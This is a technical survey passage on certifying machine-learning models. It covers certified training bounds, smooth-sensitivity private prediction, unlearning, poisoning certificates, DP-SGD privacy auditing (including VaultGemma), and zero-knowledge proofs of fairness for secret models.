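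A mixed-integer program can describe the training run exactly, but it needs quadratic constraints because unknown weights multiply unknown values, as in a hyper-network. These are harder to solve than the linear constraints in a MILP. Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on a model with ten weights, trained on 128 points for 14 batches, where an attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the intervals.

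| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation, all 14 batches together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact constraints, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The researchers also retrained the model with each label flipped in turn. For every weight, one flip produced the lowest value in the exact interval and another produced the highest, so those intervals could not be narrower. The third row shows that exact constraints help much less if the method discards the dependencies between weights after each batch.

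The exact version took about 1,500 times as long as the interval version on a tiny problem, so all larger experiments below use intervals. The exact version also cannot encode cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) provides exact bounds for particular linear models. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use the same boxes to bound how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data. They apply the method to small classifiers on top of 2026 language models and find that the bounds still loosen with depth and training time. They warn that a better certificate may reflect a tighter box rather than a better model.

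### From stable labels to private ones

The bank could use AGT's certificates to identify which labels need noise. But adding noise only to those labels can expose a record, as the median example showed.

Smooth sensitivity, the remedy that Nissim and colleagues proposed, also takes account of datasets further away. Let A(n) be the highest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from the real one in at most n records. The smooth sensitivity is

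the largest value of e^(−βn) · A(n) over all n ≥ 0,

where β controls how quickly distant datasets stop mattering. Changing one record changes this quantity by a factor of at most e^β, so the amount of noise reveals little.

For a yes-or-no label, local sensitivity is either 0 or 1. Suppose the label is stable under n′ substitutions. Any dataset fewer than n′ substitutions away has a local sensitivity of 0, because all its neighbours are within n′ substitutions and give the same label. Any dataset with a local sensitivity of 1 is therefore at least n′ substitutions away, so the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn′).

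This leads to a method for private prediction, in which the bank keeps an ordinary network to itself, adds noise to the network's label (0 or 1), and approves the application if the result is above 0.5. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values unusually often, and its scale is 6/ε times the smooth sensitivity. The method satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 if β is at most ε/6.

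With ε = 2, β = 1/3 and n′ = 15, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−5), or 0.0067, while the global sensitivity is 1. Noise calibrated to the smooth sensitivity bound has a scale of 0.02 and reverses the label 1.3% of the time. The standard method, Laplace noise calibrated to the global sensitivity, reverses it 18% of the time.

The advantage depends on strong certificates. If AGT certifies nothing, the Cauchy noise reverses the label 45% of the time, much worse than the standard method. At ε = 2, the Cauchy method is better only when n′ is at least 7. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) found a similar limit for numerical predictions. Even in the best case, Cauchy noise gave smaller errors only when the smooth sensitivity was below about 0.117 times the global sensitivity.

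Sosnin and colleagues write that any upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can set the noise. This seems too permissive, because the bound must also change gradually between neighbouring datasets. The interval version meets this condition if the bank tests every n up to some maximum, because a label certified at 15 for one dataset is then certified at 14 or more for its neighbours. But each n needs its own training run, and Wicker and colleagues recommend testing fewer than ten values to save time.

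Suppose the bank tests only 5 and 15. For one applicant, AGT could certify the label at 15 with Maria's record in the data, but only at 14 with someone else's record in its place. The bank would use n′ = 15 in the first case, giving a 1.3% chance of a reversed label, and n′ = 5 in the second, giving a 27% chance. The ratio between these chances is about 21, but an ε of 2 allows at most 7.4, so the bank would not provide the privacy it claimed.

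Even when the bank tests every value, ε adds up over repeated queries, as it does with LUCID. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) therefore sets a budget of queries, beyond which the protection degrades. The bank also cannot publish n′ beside each answer, because n′ depends on the training data. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) notes the same problem with its own data-dependent privacy bounds, and uses smooth sensitivity to release them safely.

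### Clusters, retinal scans and film reviews

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on three two-label tasks:

- **Synthetic clusters.** The model sorts 3,000 points into the two clusters they came from. Certificates are strong far from the decision boundary and worthless close to it.
- **Retinal scans.** The researchers first trained a network to recognise abnormal scans, leaving out one type of abnormality, drusen. They then trained only its last layers on 7,754 drusen scans, treating these as the private data.
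- **Film reviews.** The language model GPT-2 turns each of 40,000 reviews into 768 numbers, and a network with 100 hidden units predicts whether the review is positive.

On all three, noise based on smooth sensitivity kept accuracy close to the noise-free model's at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. The gains were largest for the clusters, which are well separated, and for the reviews, where the training set is large.

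In the earlier experiments by Wicker and colleagues, AGT certified well over 90% of the retinal test scans when few records could change. Accuracy on drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending heavily on the clipping limit. Lowering the limit produced more certificates but made the model less accurate. For the reviews, accuracy reached almost 80%, and AGT could certify some labels against 50 changed records. Each run took about 55 seconds, compared with 25 for ordinary training. The certificates weakened as training went on, so stopping early gave better privacy.

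These conditions favour AGT. The trained parts are shallow, the batches contain thousands of records, and the privacy guarantee does not cover the data used to train GPT-2 or the first retinal model. The comparison is also only with noise scaled to the global sensitivity, a weak baseline. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that private prediction has usually given a worse trade-off than private training methods such as DP-SGD.

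Ghitu and Wicker extend AGT to numerical predictions and use its boxes to add noise to the weights, so that the bank can publish the model. On California house prices with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the prediction method's error was 4.5 times lower than that of a method with noise based on global sensitivity, but it was less accurate than averaging the predictions of models trained on separate parts of the data. The method for publishing weights beat DP-SGD in some tests where both used the same settings, but a version of DP-SGD tuned for accuracy apparently did best throughout. The noise grows with the number of weights, so they recommend their method for compact models or for a small trainable part of a larger one.

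### Deletion requests

A person may ask the bank to delete their record, and data-protection law may require the bank to comply. Retraining after every request takes a lot of computation. A common compromise, SISA, trains several models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the one that used the deleted record. That model is offline during retraining, so an attacker who sends enough deletion requests can take all the models offline at once.

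With AGT, the bank can train with a box for up to n removals and check each new prediction against it. If every model in the box gives the same label, retraining without the deleted records would give that label too, so the bank can return it now and retrain later. Removal certificates are stronger than privacy certificates because the bank doesn't have to allow for unknown new records. Wicker and colleagues could certify predictions against up to five times as many changes as for privacy on the retinal scans, and about twice as many on the reviews.

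Certified unlearning makes a different promise. As *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) defines it, an unlearning method U must produce a model that is hard to tell from a retrained one. For a training algorithm A, a dataset D, deleted records M and every set T of possible models,

P(U(A(D), M) is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without M) is in T) + δ.

This has the form of differential privacy, but it compares an edited model with a retrained one. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explains that such methods typically add noise to the weights, and that most of their proofs require the error function to be convex, which it generally isn't for neural networks. Some recent methods do cover neural networks.

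AGT does not edit the model, so a stable prediction may justify delaying retraining but does not remove a record's influence. In the one-weight example, an applicant with an income of 0.9 gets a loan whichever record is missing. But the weight is 1.75 with all five records and 1.675 without the one whose target is 2.4, so the current weight still reflects that record.

The proofs behind certified unlearning concern mathematical models, but companies release files of rounded numbers. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore check the file itself before release. When applied to four published methods, their check changed some decisions about whether to release a model.

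### Poisoned training data

The same boxes can also be used to check safety. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training records to make the finished model fail. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced AGT's method for this purpose, and the privacy work developed alongside it. If a label is stable under 15 substitutions, an attacker who replaces any 15 records cannot change it. The bank uses this stability to reduce the noise it adds for privacy, but for safety it also needs the label to be correct.

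AGT can also model attackers who can make only small changes to features or labels, rather than substitute whole examples, which usually gives a smaller box. On the retinal task, Sosnin and colleagues considered an attacker who mislabels some of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch. The attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model without the extra training.

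Some attacks also plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer when it appears in a later input. A certificate must then cover changes to the training data and to the new input together. On the retinal task, allowing changes of 0.009 per pixel to the new input brought guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data.

A rival method, deep partition aggregation (DPA), splits the training data among many models and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each altered record can affect only one model, so overturning a large majority requires altering many records. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every setting that Sosnin and colleagues compared. However, DPA used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while AGT used one model and took a few seconds.

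## Proving and auditing differentially private training

With AGT, the bank adds noise to the network's answers. Adding noise during training is more common and also protects the weights. The standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the baseline in the earlier comparisons with LUCID and AGT. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced its usual form. The privacy proof applies to the training algorithm, so nobody has to verify the finished network.

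### Clipping and noise

The obvious alternative is to train normally and add noise to the final weights. Abadi and colleagues reject it because nobody has a tight limit on how much the final weights depend on one record, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the network. DP-SGD limits each record's influence at every step instead:

1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with probability q.
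2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch. If its length, taken over all the weights together, is more than C, scale it down to C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for each weight.
4. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights.

Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, but it can do so after averaging them, which would not limit any one record's share of the average.

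In the one-weight example from the previous section, the five records have gradients of −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 and −1.4. With C = 1, the last two become −1 and the total is −4.4. Removing a record changes the total by at most 1. With σ = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so it is hard to tell from the noisy total whether any one record was there.

The noise also hides most of what the bank wanted to learn. Without it, this step would raise the weight by 0.44, and the noise typically shifts the weight by 0.4 in either direction. A batch of 10,000 records needs no more noise than this batch of five, but the typical shift would be only 0.0002, so DP-SGD works best with very large batches.

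Gaussian noise requires δ > 0 to cover rare, extreme outputs. As Sato (2026) explains in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, a sufficiently extreme output can be any number of times more likely with a record than without it.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each training step reveals a little about the data, and training can take thousands of steps. A privacy accountant is a procedure that tracks the total privacy loss. Choosing batches at random reduces this loss because, with q = 0.01, a given record is left out of 99 steps in 100 on average, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

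Simple accounting adds up the worst case for every step, although a single run is unlikely to produce very revealing outputs at every step. Abadi and colleagues' "moments accountant" instead tracks the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the record and its probability without it. The method adds up certain averages of this loss over all the steps and converts the total to ε only at the end.

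For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant gives 1.26. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% certain that a given record was in the training data could become 99.99% certain under the first bound, but only 78% certain under the second. Both bounds apply to the same training run, and the second is lower only because the proof is better. A proved ε is therefore an upper bound, and the true leakage can be much lower.

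*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) quotes a formula that directly limits an attacker's average accuracy. For this run the limit is about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The guarantee protects each person who contributes one record. It holds against an attacker who knows the training method, sees the weights and controls all the other records. It does not stop the network from learning general patterns. If people in Maria's district often default, the network can learn this from her neighbours' records and refuse her a loan, whether or not her own record is in the data.

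### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 pieces of text in each batch. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

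The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The team cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the guarantee does not cover a whole long document or everything one person wrote. The training mix could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so a sequence that appears seven times has an ε of 14, which guarantees almost no protection.

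According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma learns essentially nothing about a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They would prefer to protect each user's whole contribution where the data shows who wrote what. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise advises evaluators to check the unit of protection along with ε, in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025). It also advises them to check the implementation and the security of the raw data, neither of which ε measures.

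The loss of quality is large. The table gives scores in per cent on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the team describe the result as comparable to a non-private model from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Still, the especially poor TriviaQA score is what one would expect, since many trivia answers appear in few documents and private training limits what a model can learn from each. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy.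 On AI topics, VaultGemma's average factuality score was 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3.

To test for memorisation, the team gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every non-private Gemma model showed some. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose text that appears at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these passages exactly, and Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of similar size, completed 10.7%. The two results are compatible because the privacy guarantee is very weak for text that occurs many times.

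### How a correct proof fails in code

The proof assumes that the program implements the algorithm exactly, but even careful teams depart from the algorithm. Abadi and colleagues' analysis assumes independently chosen batches, but for efficiency they shuffled the records and divided them into batches. The VaultGemma team also began with ordinary batches before switching to random ones. They pad or trim each batch to a fixed size and account for this in their privacy analysis.

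*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 open-source privacy libraries and reports 13 violations. Its tool runs a program on one dataset and records the noisy outputs, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset, reusing those outputs instead of generating new ones. Any code that is supposed to depend only on the noisy outputs should behave identically in both runs, so a difference reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether the values that receive noise differ between the runs by more than the program assumes.

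Many of the bugs were ordinary mistakes. One library removed outliers from the data but then calculated its statistics from the original data. Another used a formula that could set the noise to zero. A third took its list of possible labels from the records, so a label that only one person had would reveal that person's presence in the data. The tool found no errors in the DP-SGD implementation in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise code. However, it can only catch errors that show up on the datasets it tries.

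Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, had a subtler problem in step 4 of the algorithm, which divides by the expected batch size. That size depends on the number of records, so if neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record, the divisor differs too. The standard proof covers only the noisy total before the division. With four records instead of five, the noise on every weight is 25% larger. An attacker can measure this difference because a network with thousands of weights provides thousands of samples of the noise.

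*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audited four published methods and found more leakage than their proofs allow. The experiments used datasets of only four and five records, where the effect is strongest. With 60,000 records, the noise differs by less than 0.002%, although the paper calculates that the three methods that divide by the expected batch size still provide less privacy than claimed. The problem disappears if the number of records is public, because dividing by a public number reveals nothing. VaultGemma's accounting avoids the problem by comparing the real dataset with one in which a blank replaces a sequence, so both are the same size.

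### Machine-checked proofs

A type system is one way to close the gap between proof and program. It labels each value and rejects the program if the labels are incompatible. *Duet* (2019), a programming language for private data analysis, has a type system that tracks how much one person's data can affect each result. It can automatically check a whole gradient-descent program, including the clipping. But developers have to write the program in Duet, and Cebere and colleagues say such languages have seen little practical use because they are hard to learn and to fit into existing systems.

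Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, have had more success with small components. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) used the proof assistant Lean to build SampCert, which contains more than 12,000 lines of proof and mainly targets the code that generates noise. Computers normally round random numbers, and rounding can make some outputs possible with one dataset but impossible with its neighbour, so a single such output reveals which of the two was used. SampCert draws whole-number noise with exact arithmetic, and Lean checks that the noise follows the intended Laplace or Gaussian distribution. Lean also checks the rules for combining private steps. Amazon Web Services uses the verified generators in its own privacy product.

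Sato then proved a privacy bound for noisy gradient descent itself, in a library of about 18,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The theorem does not directly cover DP-SGD, because the program in the proof adds noise after every record, while DP-SGD adds it once per batch. Sato also calls the bound rough. With the settings that gave ε = 1.26 above, it gives an ε of more than 30.

None of these tools checks the complete training code of a model like VaultGemma. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a company ran the program it describes, but not that the program's privacy analysis is correct.

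### What a successful attack proves

An auditor attacks the training algorithm and uses the attack's success rate to calculate a lower bound on ε.

Suppose an auditor trains many networks with Maria's record and many without it, and an attack guesses which is which. Let S be the set of networks for which the attack answers "with". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of S when her record is in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability when it is not. Putting both into the definition of differential privacy gives

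TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, and δ = 0, then ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.79, so no proof of a smaller ε can be correct for this program.

The auditor can only estimate these rates, so must allow for sampling error. If the 60% and 10% come from 100 networks of each kind, standard 95% confidence intervals support only ε ≥ 1.04. With 1,000 of each, the lower bound rises to about 1.55.

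A proof gives an upper limit on ε and an audit gives a lower limit, so neither can replace the other. A failed attack does not show that training is private, because a better attack might succeed. A proof rules out better attacks, but only if the mathematics is right and the code follows it. If an audit's lower limit is above the proved upper limit, the proof or the program is wrong.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that a published privacy guarantee was false. They audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose public code trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 networks on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 with one extra image, mislabelled and marked with a checkerboard pattern. Their attack flagged a network as trained with the extra image if its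 error on that image was below a threshold. It flagged 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of the others. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, these counts prove that ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The bug came from dividing by the batch size twice. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which made each image's gradient 4,096 times smaller before clipping. The code then divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much one image could affect the result, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 networks, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the privacy claim with 99% confidence.

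### Auditing in one training run

Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many test records (canaries) and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and can skip any that are uncertain. If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of whether the other guesses were correct.

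Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. An ε of 1 allows about 731 correct guesses on average, and 800 is too many to attribute to chance. The simple bound from Steinke and colleagues shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.16.

On an image classifier with a proved ε of 4, the method showed that ε was at least 1.8. This was a white-box audit, in which the attacker sees the weights at every step of training. Adding the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

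### How close audits come to the proved values

*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) narrows the gap between audited and proved ε for white-box audits that use a single training run. Its lower bounds reach 63% to 84% of the proved ε, and they are tighter with 100 canaries than those of other methods with nearly 2,500. The method also detects implementation errors that earlier audits missed. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits can come within 30% of the proved value in a broad range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. For those attackers, a better proof could lower ε only slightly.

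Audits give much weaker results when the auditor has only one training run and limited access. *UniAud* (2025) describes one-run audits as significantly looser when the auditor cannot see inside training. In one test from *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model with a proved ε of 5 had an audited value of 0.086. Advertising that model as having an ε of 0.086 would be a mistake, because the leakage may really be that small for this kind of attacker or the attack may be poor, and the audit cannot show which. Some of the shortfall comes from using a single run, and *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) both study the limits of one-run audits.

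In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that treating it as the measure of privacy leads developers to add too much noise. One of their reasons is that most people an attacker might ask about were never in the training data. If 10% were, an attack with a 60% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag 6% of people correctly and 9% wrongly. Most of the people it flagged would not have been in the training data, even though the same rates imply that ε is at least 1.79.

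This is a good reason not to read an audited ε as the risk to a typical borrower, especially as auditors often choose canaries that are unusually easy to recognise. It is a weaker argument against DP-SGD, which is also meant to protect unusual borrowers. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can be sensitive in itself. If the bank had trained a network only on people who defaulted, anyone who could show that Maria's record was in the data would know she had defaulted.

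## Fairness and privacy certificates for models kept secret

Most of the verifiers in the previous sections need the network's weights. The owner of a commercial model rarely wants to hand them over, because they are valuable and publishing them can leak information about the training data. A bank could show its network to an auditor in confidence, but customers would then have to trust the auditor, and they still couldn't tell whether the bank uses the network that the auditor saw.

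Two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, allow the bank to prove a property of its network without publishing the weights.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make a commitment, the bank combines the weights with a long random number, runs them through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the resulting short string. The string is hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the weights from it. It is also binding, meaning that the bank cannot later find different weights that give the same string. Without the random number, anyone could guess the loan network's four numbers (2, 0.4, −1 and −0.3), compute the string and check whether it matched.

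A zero-knowledge proof convinces a customer that a statement about the committed weights is true and reveals nothing else about them. An honest bank can always produce a convincing proof, and a dishonest bank has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Before serving any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its network.
2. The bank proves that the committed network has the property.
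3. With each decision, the bank proves that the committed network produced it.

Without the third step, the bank could prove one network fair and use another.

The sumcheck protocol, a building block of many such proofs, lets someone check a calculation without redoing it. The bank first expresses its calculation as sums of a polynomial's values. Suppose the polynomial is f(u, v) = 3uv + 2u + 1, and the bank claims that its values at the four points where u and v are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

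1. The bank sends the line f(u, 0) + f(u, 1) = 7u + 2. The customer checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The customer picks a random number for u, say 5, where the line has the value 37. The bank now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37, which is a sum of two values instead of four.
3. The bank sends f(5, v) = 15v + 11. The customer checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and picks a random v, say 3. The bank then uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) = 56.

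If the bank had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a wrong line in the first round. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and the customer chooses from so many numbers that hitting that point is extremely unlikely, so the bank would almost certainly have another false claim to defend in the next round. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

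The bank's messages in this basic version depend on the weights, so a true zero-knowledge proof also masks the messages with random numbers. Because these proof systems work with whole numbers, the bank has to round its weights. The systems also need extra checks for ReLUs, which additions and multiplications alone cannot express.

### A certificate for each customer

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each customer a decision, a fairness certificate and a proof that both come from the committed network. The certificate is a radius. Everyone whose other features are within that distance of the customer's should get the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. The bank finds the radius as follows:

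1. Fix the protected attribute at one of its values.
2. Starting from the customer's record, search outwards through the network's linear pieces for the nearest point where the decision changes.
3. Repeat for every other value of the attribute and report the smallest distance.

A loan applicant with an income of 0.7 is 0.05 from the approval threshold if a = 0 and 0.25 if a = 1, so the radius is 0.05. To keep the proof short, FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each piece of the boundary instead of to the piece itself. The reported distance can therefore be too small but never too large.

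However, the published algorithm appears to have a gap. At an income of 0.55, the bank refuses an applicant with a = 0 and approves one with a = 1, so neither should get a certificate. But the nearest change of decision is 0.1 away for both values of the attribute, so the three steps give a radius of 0.1, twice that of the applicant at 0.7, whom the bank treats fairly. The algorithm also needs to check that the applicant would get the same decision under every value of the attribute. Neither the certification algorithm nor the proof protocol includes this check.

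FairProof also works only for tiny networks. Before serving customers, the bank has to find a point inside every linear piece, and each extra hidden unit can double the number of pieces. The largest network Yadav and colleagues tested has two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units. Producing a proof averaged 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per customer, depending on the network, and checking it took seconds. The customer learns the number of boundaries the search crossed, but nothing else about the weights.

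Yadav and colleagues do not address how to implement the commitment. Customers would need to confirm that they all have the same commitment string, because a bank that gave each group a different string could also use a different network for each group.

### Larger networks

PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), replaces the search with bound propagation. The bank runs CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, as usual. It then commits to all the intermediate values and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each step was correct.

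CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, and the bank has to prove that the lines are valid over a whole range of inputs. For a ReLU, checking the upper line at the two ends of the range is enough, because the ReLU's graph only bends upwards, so a line that is on or above it at both ends can't pass below it in between. For example, if a hidden unit's input lies between −1 and 0.4, the line (2/7)(z + 1) equals the ReLU at both ends and is therefore a valid upper line. For smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, PANDA needs checks at four points.

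The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested classify handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. Generating a proof took just under four minutes with ReLUs and about five and a half minutes with smooth activation functions, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. Keeping the model secret accounts for most of this time, since CROWN alone takes less than half a second. On FairProof's network for the Adult census data, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof.

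That network was the only fairness benchmark. The other tests concerned robustness, such as whether a small change to a patient's question alters a medical classifier's answer. Because PANDA uses bound propagation, it can also fail to certify a customer whom the network treats fairly.

The proof covers the rounded calculation, and Zhong and colleagues do not prove that its result also holds for the original network. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified. They describe a concurrent system, Azkaban, that accounts for rounding but is slower and produces much larger proofs. The code they timed leaves out random masking, so it does not yet hide the weights. They expect masking to increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

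### A fairness score from weights and averages

The obvious way to prove group fairness is to run the committed network on a dataset and prove every answer correct. For large networks this takes far too long. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the network at all. They calculate an upper bound on the gap between two groups from the weights and two kinds of statistics about each feature:

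- δ, the difference between the groups' averages.
- Δ, the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average.

For a logistic regression model, which applies a sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the features, the bound is

gap ≤ 0.25 × |w·δ| + 0.5 × (|w|·Δ),

where w is the list of weights and 0.25 is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The gap here is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This can differ from the gap in approval rates if the bank approves everyone above a cut-off.

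Suppose the bank uses such a model with an income weight of 4 and gives an applicant with an income of 0.5 a 50% chance of approval. Incomes are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1, so δ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.4. The bound is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, while the actual gap is about 0.16. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The 0.8 comes from the spread of incomes within each group and would remain even if the two groups were identical.

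This is worse for neural networks because the bound grows from layer to layer. The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results for neural networks.

| Dataset | Network | Actual gap | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary training | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Adult | First fairness method | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Adult | Both fairness methods | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German Credit | Ordinary training | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |
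| German Credit | Both fairness methods | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary training | 0.249 | 172.99 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds exceed 1 and propose using them as a fairness score, because among networks of the same design, those with smaller bounds had smaller gaps. The evidence for this is thin, with only three networks per dataset. On Adult, the second fairness method cut the gap by more than 90% but lowered the score by only 4%. Scores are also not comparable across designs. The fairer German Credit network has a worse score than the COMPAS network, although its gap is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the score for a network's size or comparing it with the scores of public models.

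The cryptography works much better than the bound. The slowest step is proving each layer's spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch its input. The bank supplies the norm along with the vectors needed to check it, which takes far less work than proving the whole calculation. For a network with 47 million parameters, producing the proof took 343 seconds on one core of a laptop, and checking it took 16 seconds. The proof was over a gigabyte.

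A customer who accepts the score also has to trust the statistics, which Zhang and colleagues suggest taking from census reports. These reports can supply group averages, but Δ has to hold for every applicant, and one very rich applicant could exceed it. The score applies only to the committed network, so the bank still has to prove that it used this network for each decision.

### Auditing the decisions that customers received

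Proving every decision separately is impractical for a busy service. According to Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, a fast existing system needs about nine minutes to prove one answer from an image classifier with 42.5 million parameters. OATH postpones these proofs to an audit and checks only a random sample:

1. **Certification.** The bank commits to a network and proves that the gap in approval rates on a dataset of its choice is below a public limit.
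2. **Service.** The customer and the bank sign the application and the decision. The customer sends the auditor a commitment to both, which reveals nothing about them.
3. **Audit.** The bank proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. For 3,800 randomly chosen decisions from each group, it also proves that the record matches the customer's commitment and that the committed network made the decision.

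Suppose the true gap is 12 percentage points and the bank wants the records to show 10. Each false record changes the approval rate of only one group, so the bank has to falsify at least 1% of the records in one of the groups. The chance that a random sample of 3,800 records misses every false one is 0.99³⁸⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁶. If the bank tried to hide only a quarter of a percentage point of the gap, it would succeed at most 0.9% of the time. The sample does not need to grow with the number of customers.

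This gives the most direct evidence of fairness in use because the audit measures decisions that real customers received, but those decisions have already affected the customers by the time they are audited. OATH also achieves group fairness by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. A network with such thresholds, like the loan network, can have equal approval rates and still refuse one of two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute, so an OATH certificate does not rule this out.

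Serving a customer takes about 0.23 seconds. The audit for logistic regression took about 83 minutes. Franzese and colleagues estimated the time for the largest networks from the speed of the existing system, without running them. For the 42.5-million-parameter classifier, they estimate that certification and the audit together require about 18,000 proofs of nine minutes each. This takes about 112 days in total, or 9.7 seconds per decision when spread over a million decisions.

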